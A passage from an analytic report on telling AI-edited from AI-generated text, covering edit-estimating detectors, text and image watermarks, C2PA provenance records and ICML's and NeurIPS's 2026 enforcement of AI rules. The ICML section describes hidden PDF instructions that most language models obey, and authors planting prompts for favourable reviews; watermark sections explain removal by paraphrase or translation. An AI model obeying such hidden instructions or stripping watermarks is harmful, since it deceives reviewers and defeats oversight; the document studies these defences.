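OriginalityAI did almost as well on text that was in fact lightly edited as it did on the originals. The amount of change doesn't fully explain the results, because LLaMA-4 and Mistral changed about the same amount, yet OriginalityAI's results on their edits were very different. The calculation may also overstate the changes, because Arabic attaches articles and some prepositions to words, so a small grammatical correction can count as a new word. The data may also contain an error, because OriginalityAI's published accuracy for each of the ten models is exactly the same at the 10% and 25% settings, although most of the models changed noticeably more at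 25%.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, avoided this problem by measuring how much each of 273,420 edited texts had actually changed. Their edit ratio is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. They found that fully generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it spreads its use of words more evenly. Editing raised the variety only slightly and lowered the entropy, so it is not just a weaker form of generation. Simple measures of style could therefore separate edited text from generated text, but they were much worse at separating edited text from human text. This is encouraging for rules that allow AI only for polishing, because enforcing them requires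 telling edited text from generated text. It is discouraging for complete bans, which require telling edited text from human text.

### Tools that estimate how much AI changed

Newer tools try to measure how much AI has edited a text. The best known is *EditLens*, by Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Pangram Labs. They had models edit human texts using 303 prompts, then measured the distance between each original and its edited version in two ways: by comparing the overall meaning of the two texts, and by counting the phrases in the edited version that have no close match in the original. They then trained a model to predict the distance from the edited version alone, since a teacher or editor rarely has the original.

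The missing original limits what any such tool can do. The best possible prediction, as the paper notes, is the average distance over all the originals that could have led to the text:

*f*(*y*) = E[Δ(*X*, *y*) | *Y* = *y*].

Suppose half the people who hand in a certain paragraph started from a rough draft at a distance of 0.5, and half from a good draft at a distance of 0.1. The best prediction is 0.3, which is off by 0.2 for every one of them.

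In tests, EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. It distinguished human text from text with any AI involvement 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the Pangram detector available at the time. On Saha and Feizi's polished texts, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the edit distance. That distance is partly a matter of judgement. Three experienced readers compared each original with two edited versions and chose the more heavily edited one. They agreed only moderately well with each other and with the distance formula (about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

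Saha and colleagues tested Pangram 3.0, which they report is the commercial version of EditLens, so their results on peer reviews are an independent check on EditLens. The tool classified three-quarters of AI-polished reviews as human, which is real progress, but it labeled over 90% of reviews "AI" when AI had expanded a person's main points.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, score each word. To train their model, MixDetect, they lined up each edited text with its original. A word that the AI left alone scores 0, an inserted word scores 1, and a replacement scores more the further its meaning is from the word it replaced. The overall amount of editing is

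*S* = *Q* × *M*,

where *Q* is the share of words that the AI changed and *M* is the average size of those changes. Light changes of size 0.2 to 60% of the words give an *S* of 0.12, and so do heavy changes of size 0.8 to 15% of them. A single score would hide this difference.

MixDetect scores a random edited word higher than a random untouched one 88.5% of the time. That is good enough to shade the parts of an essay that look heavily edited, but not to tell a student that a particular word came from a machine. When sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, MixDetect had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916, compared with 0.881 for EditLens. However, Bao and colleagues used a small version of EditLens, and the largest version had a reported score of 0.904.

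MixDetect's most reassuring result is that its average score stayed at 0.011 when people revised their own essays without AI, while AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. MixDetect is therefore responding to something more specific than good editing.

### Whether measuring the editing would settle legitimacy

Thai and colleagues argue that a score like theirs would let institutions cap AI editing and enforce the cap consistently. In principle, this is right for some rules. If a writing course allows AI to correct mistakes but not to rephrase sentences, the offence is the amount of editing. When Bao and colleagues tested nine of Grammarly's functions, "Fix any mistakes" hardly changed MixDetect's score, while paraphrasing and adding detail changed it much more. The published tests don't show how many permitted edits would exceed a strict cap, because they report accuracy at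 thresholds that balance false positives and false negatives.

A cap on the detector's score works less well for rules about who did the thinking, because an author can keep a model's ideas and lower the score by rewording them. When professional writers revised AI-generated texts, MixDetect's score fell in 97% of cases.

Both tools also have trouble with deletions. If a model removes the sentence "we tested only men" from a medical paper, the phrase-matching version of EditLens counts no change, because every remaining phrase is in the original. MixDetect misses the deletion too, because it scores only the words that remain.

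Even if the measurement were exact, a cap would also be unfair to scientists writing in a second language. The weaker the English of a draft, the more a model has to change to make it read well, so these scientists would use up more of the allowance than others who asked for the same help with equally original papers.

Bao and colleagues say that their estimates should not be the only basis for a finding of misconduct. If an author has kept the draft, an estimate may be unnecessary, because anyone can compare the two versions and see whether the model corrected a verb or added a criticism. No one could learn that from a score for the amount of editing.

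## Watermarks and provenance records

An AI system can leave evidence of its involvement by hiding a watermark in the words or pixels, or by attaching a provenance record, which is signed data about a file's origin and edits. Unlike detectors that infer AI involvement from style, these methods don't depend on whether a person writes like a chatbot, but both can mark work that AI only edited.

### How a text watermark works

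The best-known design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The company that runs the model holds a secret key. Each time the model is about to choose a token, the software takes four steps:

1. It combines the key with the preceding token to seed a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share *γ* of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
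3. It adds a small bonus, *δ*, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

The bonus matters only where the model has a real choice. With *δ* = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might be equally likely to choose "overcast" or "grey". If only "overcast" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits. If the model gives it a probability of 99.9% and it is red, the bonus lowers that only to 99.3%.

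Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model or the prompt. For *g* green tokens in a text of *T*, the score is

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the average for unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. If each word counts as one token and *γ* = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If a text of that length has 130, *z* is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

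That rate comes from the randomness of the lists, not from a sample of human essays. Common phrases are no more likely to be green than rare ones, so a watermark has no built-in bias against people who write in a second language. The rate is approximate, though. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the *z*-score produces more false positives than the theory predicts.

### Short, edited and translated text

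If 65% of the words are green, as in the example, *z* grows with the square root of the length. A 50-word text would score only 2.1. In published results, detection of textGrain, a watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026, also improves with length. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less freedom in wording. These figures are for a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the highest rate at which Pangram's strict label flagged pre-ChatGPT admissions essays.

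Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed. A replacement word is green only by chance, and it also changes the lists for the words after it. If each list depends on the *h* preceding words, a word keeps its signal only if it and those *h* words are all unchanged. When an editor changes a random quarter of the words, on average 56% of words keep their signal for *h* = 1 and 24% for *h* = 4. The *z* of 4.2 would fall to about 2.4 or 1.0, respectively. In OpenAI's own test, detection also dropped steeply, to 17%, after a quarter of the words had changed.

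*ByteMark* (2026) seems more encouraging. Four watermarking methods still had an AUROC above 0.95 after random deletions or insertions amounting to 15% of the words. But according to the paper, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold chosen for unedited text.

Translating a watermarked text with another tool replaces all its words and removes the watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that paraphrasing with a second model weakens the watermark substantially. It also cites a proof that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. People can also weaken a watermark unintentionally. Adobe Experience League gives the example of a company that uses a second model to put watermarked text into its house style.

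### SynthID and other watermarks in use

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text hides its signal in the random draw instead of adding a bonus. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidate words using its ordinary probabilities. The key and the preceding words, usually four, determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The model uses the candidate with the higher score and chooses at random if they tie. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and "overcast" scores 1 while "grey" scores 0. The model then picks "overcast" unless both draws produce "grey", so the chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 75%. The scores may be reversed elsewhere in the text, so neither word becomes more common overall. The full system runs several rounds with more candidates.

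Google tested watermarking on about 20 million live Gemini responses. According to the summary in *Watermarking* (2026), users' feedback showed no statistically significant loss of quality, and detection was stronger for longer and less predictable text. This is good evidence that watermarking needn't make a chatbot worse, but it doesn't show how often a teacher who relied on the watermark would be right.

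SynthID is most widespread in media other than text. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes software that adds the watermark to a finished image, whichever model made it. By May 2026 Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI, NVIDIA and others had adopted the system. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October, as Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes the detector as a tool for checking images, video and audio, so a teacher can't use it to check an essay.

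Text watermarks spread in 2026, as EU law began to require AI providers to mark what their systems generate. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that support it. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings. OpenAI is adding the textGrain watermark to ChatGPT, but only in the EU by default.

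Access to the text detectors is limited. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's is in private preview for groups that include regulators, journalists and educational organisations. A university might therefore be able to test an essay when the student who wrote it can't. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no error rates when it announced its watermark.

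Outsiders can't easily tell whether text carries a watermark without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do this with Claude's text. A published test found no watermark in ten initial configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable's word choices that was missing from two other Claude models. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and some versions of the prompt more than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov set in advance. An open model with no watermark also produced a shift of similar size.

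### What a watermark does to a person's draft

Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. To apply the green-list formula to the 300-word scientific paragraph discussed earlier, assume that 65% of the words a model freely chooses are green, compared with 50% of a person's words. When a model polishes a draft, it outputs the whole paragraph but has little choice about the words it copies, so only its replacements carry much signal.

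| History of the paragraph | Words the model chose | Average *z* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist wrote it unaided | 0 | 0 |
| Model polished the scientist's draft | 60 | 1.0 |
| Model translated the scientist's draft | 300 | 5.2 |
| Model expanded the scientist's notes | 228 | 3.9 |
| Model generated it, then the scientist replaced half the words | 150 | At most 2.6 |

With a threshold of 4, a detector would usually flag the translation and miss the edited chatbot paragraph. A cap on the model's share of the words has the same perverse result. The detector would flag the expanded paragraph about half the time.

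The polished paragraph scores low only because it is short. In a 6,000-word paper with the same degree of polishing, *z* would average about 4.6, so the detector would usually flag the paper even though its author had followed the rule. The flag would correctly indicate that a model had chosen some of the words.

Someone with the key could try to estimate how many words the model chose. In the polished paper, 53% of the words would be green, whatever its length. But predictable subjects also lower the green share, so an AI-written mathematical proof could have a similar green share to an AI-polished psychology essay. Even an exact count would show only who chose the words. OpenAI says text watermarks don't measure how much a person contributed, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

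The Next Web argues that a watermark catches honest users and misses deliberate cheats. That is true of cheats who know to run the text through an unmarked model, but a watermark will still catch careless ones who paste in a chatbot's answer. Like a detector's flag, a watermark is most useful where a rule forbids AI altogether, because it doesn't single out any particular use of the model. By contrast, some conferences have targeted one use by hiding instructions in papers to catch reviewers who upload the papers to a chatbot.

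### Signed records of how a file was made

A provenance record can hold much more detail than a watermark. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of media and technology companies, and its records are called Content Credentials. To create one, software lists what happened to the file, calculates a hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents), and signs both with a private key. The signer is typically the organisation behind the camera, editing program or AI system, not the person using it. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

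A valid signature shows who made a statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. C2PA's *Content Credentials* says the standard should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", only whether it is correctly formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering.

The record lists actions such as creating, opening, cropping or adjusting the colours of a file. In an example from C2PA, a newspaper's picture editor opens a photo from a C2PA-enabled camera, crops it and darkens its edges. The record for the new version can list those edits and link back to the camera's own record. A separate field, the digital source type, describes how content came into being. It uses a vocabulary from the press standards body IPTC, which includes these types:

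| Digital source type | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| digitalCapture | A photo or recording from a camera or similar device |
| humanEdits | Changes that a person made with non-generative tools |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Existing media that someone changed or added to with generative AI |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Media that a generative model produced |

The composite type distinguishes a retouched photo from a wholly generated picture, which a SynthID result can't do. But it covers every generative edit, from removing a speck of dust to replacing a face. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes a further option, in which the record marks the regions of an image that AI changed. A viewer could then see that the change was in a corner of the sky, but not what was there before.

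Taking a screenshot of a picture, converting the file or saving it again can strip its C2PA record, and then a generated picture and an ordinary photo both have no record. OpenAI therefore adds a SynthID watermark, which can survive a screenshot, to images that carry C2PA records. This combination can work against honest editors. If a photographer removes a lamp post with AI and someone screenshots the picture, the watermark may survive while the record that explained the edit is lost.

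Apple tries to avoid marking trivial edits. Since iOS 27.2, its Photos app has added a SynthID watermark when a user extends a picture with AI, but its Clean Up tool marks only larger retouches, according to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026). Removing a blemish from a portrait therefore leaves no mark. But a small retouch can also mislead, for example by removing a knife from someone's hand.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

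Photographers objected when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used a label that ignored these distinctions. Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. It used industry-standard signals in the files to decide which pictures to label. Photographers soon found the label on real photos. The photography site PetaPixel found that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger it, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

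At the start of July 2024, Meta changed the label to "AI info", explaining that retouching tools had added the signals to pictures with only minor changes. The new wording satisfied few photographers. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* reported that clicking the label still brought up the words "made with AI" and an explanation that the image might be generated or edited. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that the system would still "punish" photographers for using Photoshop more than it would punish people for generating whole images.

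The signals may have been correct, since the photographers had used generative tools. Meta's mistake was to label a picture as made by AI whenever it had evidence of any AI edit. The "AI info" label is accurate for more pictures, but viewers learn less from it because it covers both a photo with a speck removed and a scene generated by AI.

For ads made with its own AI tools, Meta now bases labels on how significant the change is. Resizing and colour correction need no label. Ads that AI fully created or materially edited carry an "AI info" label in a menu, or next to the word "Sponsored" if the image includes a photorealistic person generated by AI. Viewers might care more about how significantly AI changed an ad than about whether it contains any AI signal, though someone still has to decide which edits are material.

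### Certifying the camera or the author

Some of these problems would disappear if institutions certified work made without AI instead of trying to mark everything made with it. An honest photojournalist wants to keep the camera's record of a photo, so institutions would not have to rely on deceivers to keep an AI mark they have every reason to remove. A newspaper can use that record to check where the photo came from and which edits followed, instead of guessing from the pixels.

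A camera's provenance record can't show that the scene was genuine. Someone could use a certified camera to photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the record would accurately identify the image as a photograph. Certification would also burden honest people who have older cameras or whose files have lost their records.

Certifying human-written text is harder still, because no device captures where the words came from the way a camera's sensor captures a scene. Software could sign a record that a person typed each word, but that person might have been copying from a chatbot on another screen. Few authors may qualify anyway, since most biomedical papers now show signs of LLM help.

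A missing provenance record is stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine items carry one. If no fakes carry a camera record and only 5% of genuine photos do, a fake is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as a genuine photo to lack one, so a missing record is almost no evidence. If 95% of genuine photos carried one, a fake would be 20 times as likely to lack it.

The same calculation applies to a missing AI mark. If 60% of AI images have a detectable watermark and no other images do, a missing mark is 2.5 times as likely for an image made without AI as for an AI image. But if people who want to deceive strip the mark from nine in ten of their AI images, the ratio for their images is only about 1.1, so a missing mark is almost no evidence about the images that matter most.

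## Two conferences that enforced their AI rules

In 2026 two large machine-learning conferences rejected hundreds of papers over illegitimate AI use and published their methods. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) planted a test in the papers it sent to reviewers, and one track of NeurIPS ran its submissions through an AI-writing detector. ICML's test almost never flags anyone by coincidence, but it missed most violations. The detector catches a wider range of AI writing, but nobody has properly measured how often it flags a whole paper that AI only polished.

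### ICML's hidden instructions

ICML had two policies for reviewers. The conservative one banned LLMs completely. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that half of the reviewers were happy with either policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 16% preferred the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML did not assign the ban to any reviewer who had strongly preferred the permissive policy.

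To test compliance, ICML hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that an LLM would process but a person wouldn't see. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review. ICML drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain the phrases.

ICML found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews the ban covered. They came from 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. A person checked every case, in part to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden instruction. ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

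Some reviewers also lost their own papers. Each paper submitted to ICML must have a qualified author nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer" of other people's work. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reciprocal reviewers. It first attributed the rejections to all 506 reviewers, then issued a correction explaining that the other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The rejections also penalized co-authors, who may not have known about the offending review.

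### Why false positives are rare

ICML adapted its test from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Choosing phrases at random from a dictionary limits false positives however people write, as random choices do in a watermark. If a review happens to contain *k* of the dictionary's *W* phrases, the chance that it contains a randomly chosen one is *k*/*W*. A reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot therefore runs no special risk of being falsely flagged.

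Small risks add up over 53,000 reviews, which is why it helps to require two phrases. Suppose every honest review contains eight phrases from the dictionary. With one chosen phrase per paper, the expected number of false flags would be 53,000 × 8/170,000, or about 2.5. With two, the chance for each review is

(8 × 7) / (170,000 × 169,999),

which is about two in a billion. Over all the reviews, the chance of even one false flag is then about 1 in 10,000. The eight is only an assumption, but Agarwal and colleagues report the same overall probability, 0.0001, for the reviews under the ban.

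Some phrases are much more common than others, so Rao and colleagues added a safeguard. Before checking which phrases the organisers chose, their software counts how often each dictionary phrase appears in the reviews. If the total is too high, it sets aside the most common phrases, or the reviews containing the most phrases, until the chance of any false flag falls below a chosen limit. In tests on over 10,000 reviews of papers without hidden instructions, the software produced no false flags.

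These calculations cover only coincidences. A reviewer might also find the instruction and quote it, so ICML had people check the flags. Hidden instructions can also harm authors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes a reviewer named Auer, who sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. He found such an instruction in a paper for NeurIPS, which also used hidden instructions in 2026, and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He withdrew the objection after finding instructions in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit. His suspicion was reasonable, since authors have a motive to hide prompts that ask for a good review, and ICML's rules treat that as misconduct.

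A correct flag shows that a model processed the PDF and that some of its output reached the review, but the model may not have written the whole review. A reviewer could pick up the phrases by asking a chatbot to polish a draft with the paper attached. That would violate a complete ban but could be allowed under the permissive policy. The same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action on the flagged reviews.

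### How much the test missed

The test works well on people who upload a paper and paste in the answer. Shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time. In Rao and colleagues' earlier experiments, the best version, which asked for a made-up citation, worked 98.6% of the time on average. Over 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them.

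But reviewers could use an LLM in many ways without triggering the test. A reviewer who pastes only a draft review into a chatbot doesn't upload the PDF, and one who asks it to explain a theorem may copy nothing into the review. Reviewers could also remove the phrases, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only some of the most careless violations.

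An anonymous survey after the conference suggests that ICML missed most of the reviewers who broke its ban. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught. Of the 732 respondents who said they had been under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. About 11,000 reviewers were under the ban, so if the respondents were typical, roughly 2,400 broke it without getting caught, nearly five for each one who was. The respondents probably weren't typical, because winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

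Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classed only 52% of those written under the ban as human-written. It classed the rest as "AI" or "Mixed", but some of these may have been legitimate, since the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers. In Saha and colleagues' small Grammarly test, described earlier, Pangram classed 11 of 100 corrected reviews as "Mixed". Even if every reviewer who followed the ban had used a grammar checker, and Pangram had classed 11% of their reviews as "Mixed", about 41% of all reviews under the ban would still have involved banned AI use. The survey's figure may be lower because some reviewers were reluctant to confess, even anonymously, or because those who followed the rules were more willing to answer.

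The ban changed behaviour. Kim and colleagues took some of the reviewers who would accept either policy and randomly assigned each to one of the two. Pangram classed 48% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those written under the permissive policy. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reviewers' promise from that of their fear of getting caught.

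In a separate randomised comparison, ICML accepted 27.0% of papers whose reviewers were all under the ban and 26.5% of papers under the permissive policy. Such a small difference is only weak evidence that AI-written reviews are harmless, because many reviewers in both groups used AI and some reviewers of the permissive-policy papers were under the ban.

ICML had no comparable way to enforce the limits in its permissive policy. Among survey respondents who reviewed under that policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it explicitly forbade, such as having a model identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Some respondents blamed heavy workloads, and others said they were unsure what the policy allowed.

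### NeurIPS's rule for position papers

NeurIPS's position paper track publishes arguments about what the field should do. For 2026 its chairs required authors to write the papers substantially themselves, using AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors could use AI in their research, but they had to state how they had used it in preparing the paper and attest that they had followed the rule. In June NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 submissions, and another 123 unless their authors could show that they had complied.

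The chairs used Pangram, which by default splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it puts the probability of AI text above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, not that AI wrote every word. To see whether the scores were unusual, the chairs compared them with those of papers from other venues:

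| Papers | Number | Score of at least 50% | Score of at least 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS dataset and evaluation papers, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and its papers resemble many of the position papers. Its 2022 papers predate ChatGPT, so their scores show that Pangram doesn't simply misclassify this kind of academic argument as AI text. The 2025 comparison is less clear because the FAccT papers had all passed peer review, which may have removed some AI-written ones, whereas the position papers were submissions.

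The detector can flag a long window of text even if AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs reran the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter windows also make AI text harder to detect. Ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the shorter ones.

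The chairs then combined the scores with other information:

| Outcome | Score | Other condition | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected, normally without appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejected, normally without appeal | At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
| Rejected, normally without appeal | At least 50% | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
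| Rejected unless the authors gave evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The rejections add up to 178, but other counts don't match. NeurIPS gives the total number of submissions as both 969 and 971. More importantly, the 12.7% of submissions with a score of at least 90% would be about 123 papers, but the table lists only 77, and NeurIPS doesn't explain the difference. The other 46 may be among the rejections in the next two rows, if the chairs counted papers there whenever an extra condition applied. Or one figure might be a copying error, since the 123 papers that could appeal also make up 12.7% of submissions.

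The thresholds were more lenient than the number of rejections suggests. With the shorter windows, about 605 papers scored at least 50%, and roughly half of them faced no penalty. Most of these presumably scored below 80%, and their authors had declared some AI use.

### Whether polishing could have triggered a rejection

To check that the rule's permitted uses wouldn't trigger Pangram, the chairs took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers. They had GPT-5.5 make edits ranging from proofreading to heavy copy-editing and translation. Pangram flagged none of the versions the chairs considered permissible or borderline, and it flagged the clearly forbidden ones, such as passages that AI wrote from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage that AI had completed if AI wrote 20% or less of it.

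Ten passages are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. If Pangram flagged 26% of passages edited in a certain way, it would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Testing several kinds of editing on the same ten passages adds less evidence than testing new passages would. The chairs also used only one model, and in Saha and colleagues' experiment Pangram's false positive rate varied tenfold with the model that did the polishing.

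However, NeurIPS rejected whole papers, not single passages. The earlier calculation for a 20-window paper showed that Pangram is very unlikely to flag most of a polished paper by mistake unless its errors tend to occur together. Saha and colleagues therefore say that their false positive rate of about 3% for polished reviews doesn't necessarily contradict the NeurIPS decisions. The 2025 FAccT papers offer some indirect reassurance, because only about two of the 204 scored 50% or more, even though many of their authors had probably polished them with AI.

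Heavier editing is riskier. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 64% of older abstracts after a model had rewritten them to sound better. If Pangram had an independent 64% chance of flagging each window in a 60-window paper, the paper would almost certainly score above 50%, but it would reach 80% less than 1% of the time. Such a paper would probably escape rejection if its author had declared the editing. Whether the editing broke the rule is debatable, because the chairs classed heavy copy-editing and structural rewriting as "borderline permissible".

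### Who should have to prove what

Critics argued that NeurIPS had relied too heavily on Pangram. One researcher on Reddit called it an uncalibrated detector. When a calibrated detector gives passages a 0.75 probability of containing AI text, about 75% of them do. Calibration depends on the mix of texts, and the chairs had no large collection of position papers that people had written and AI had only polished. According to PulseAugur, the researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%, but acknowledged that this didn't necessarily mean AI had written them. These scores are below the 80% threshold, but a paper with 69% could have been rejected if its author had declared no AI use. The scores would be strong evidence against Pangram only if the chairs had written those papers without AI.

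Another objection concerns the 50% threshold for authors who denied using AI. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes a debate over circular reasoning in the process. If the detector's score is the only reason to disbelieve an author's declaration, the declaration can't count as independent evidence against that author. A truthful author with a high score would be worse off than one who admitted using AI.

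A better argument for the lower threshold is that an author who denies all AI use can't explain a high score by saying that AI polished the paper, so the relevant false positive rate is the one for unaided writing. None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50%, which suggests this rate is low. The argument doesn't apply to authors who made no declaration, since they may have polished their papers with AI and forgotten to mention it.

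For the 123 papers open to appeal, authors had until 15 June to provide an online version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI and another from just after AI's heaviest edits. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that they had checked the final text. NeurIPS said it might accept equivalent evidence. A version history is much more direct evidence of whether a paper broke the rule than a detector's score is. But the policy hadn't told authors to keep drafts, and someone who wrote in a single file on a laptop might have had none. An author who used no AI couldn't identify the two versions. Those whom NeurIPS considered clear violators normally couldn't present this evidence, although an old draft could have cleared them too.

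The chairs replied that reviewers shouldn't have to do extra work because of authors' choices. Even if an author has verified every line of an AI-written paper, readers can't see that, so volunteer reviewers have to check the argument without knowing whether anyone already has. The chairs said it would be inappropriate to burden the research community with distinguishing more finely between responsible and irresponsible users, and that authors who rely heavily on AI should keep records instead.

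Some reviewers share this concern. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, they pledge to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, because they can't assume that the claims reflect the authors' own judgement. But they also state that they aren't suggesting papers be accepted or rejected on evidence of AI text alone. The burden on reviewers is a good reason for a conference to refuse AI-written prose, but a weaker reason to conclude, without hearing from the authors, that they broke a promise.

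NeurIPS does not appear to have published the results of the appeals. Those results would be useful because each complete appeal would include the paper before and after AI editing. If many authors showed that they had only polished their papers, the risk to honest authors would be much higher than the chairs' test suggested.

### Were 21% of ICLR reviews AI-generated?

Emi (2025) estimated in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were fully AI-generated, and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. The estimate was widely reported in November 2025, after a researcher offered a bounty for an analysis of the conference's public reviews. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector used in the analysis.

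False positives on unaided writing can't explain the estimate. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that Pangram labelled none of more than 10,000 reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated and only 12 as AI-edited to any degree.

Careful AI polishing also explains little of the 21%. If 60% of the ICLR reviews were AI-polished, and Pangram misclassified those as AI-generated at the 3.1% rate found in Saha and colleagues' experiment, that would account for 1.9 percentage points.

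Saha and colleagues suspect that the estimate includes many reviews that mix human and AI contributions. In their tests, Pangram labelled as "AI" about 20% of reviews polished with prompts loose enough to let the model add content, and over 90% of reviews in which a model had expanded a person's main points. If 60% of the ICLR reviews had been polished with such loose prompts, they would account for 12 percentage points of the estimate.

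Reviews expanded from notes could account for even more. In the ICML survey, 22.8% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM to expand notes into full text. If the same share of ICLR reviews were written that way, and Pangram labeled 92.6% of them AI-generated, they alone would make up 21% of all ICLR reviews. The close match is a coincidence, since the two conferences had different reviewers and rules, and some reviewers may have expanded only a sentence or two. Emi also used an early version of the tool with five categories, while Saha and colleagues tested a later one with three. Still, mixed reviews could plausibly make up most of the 21%.

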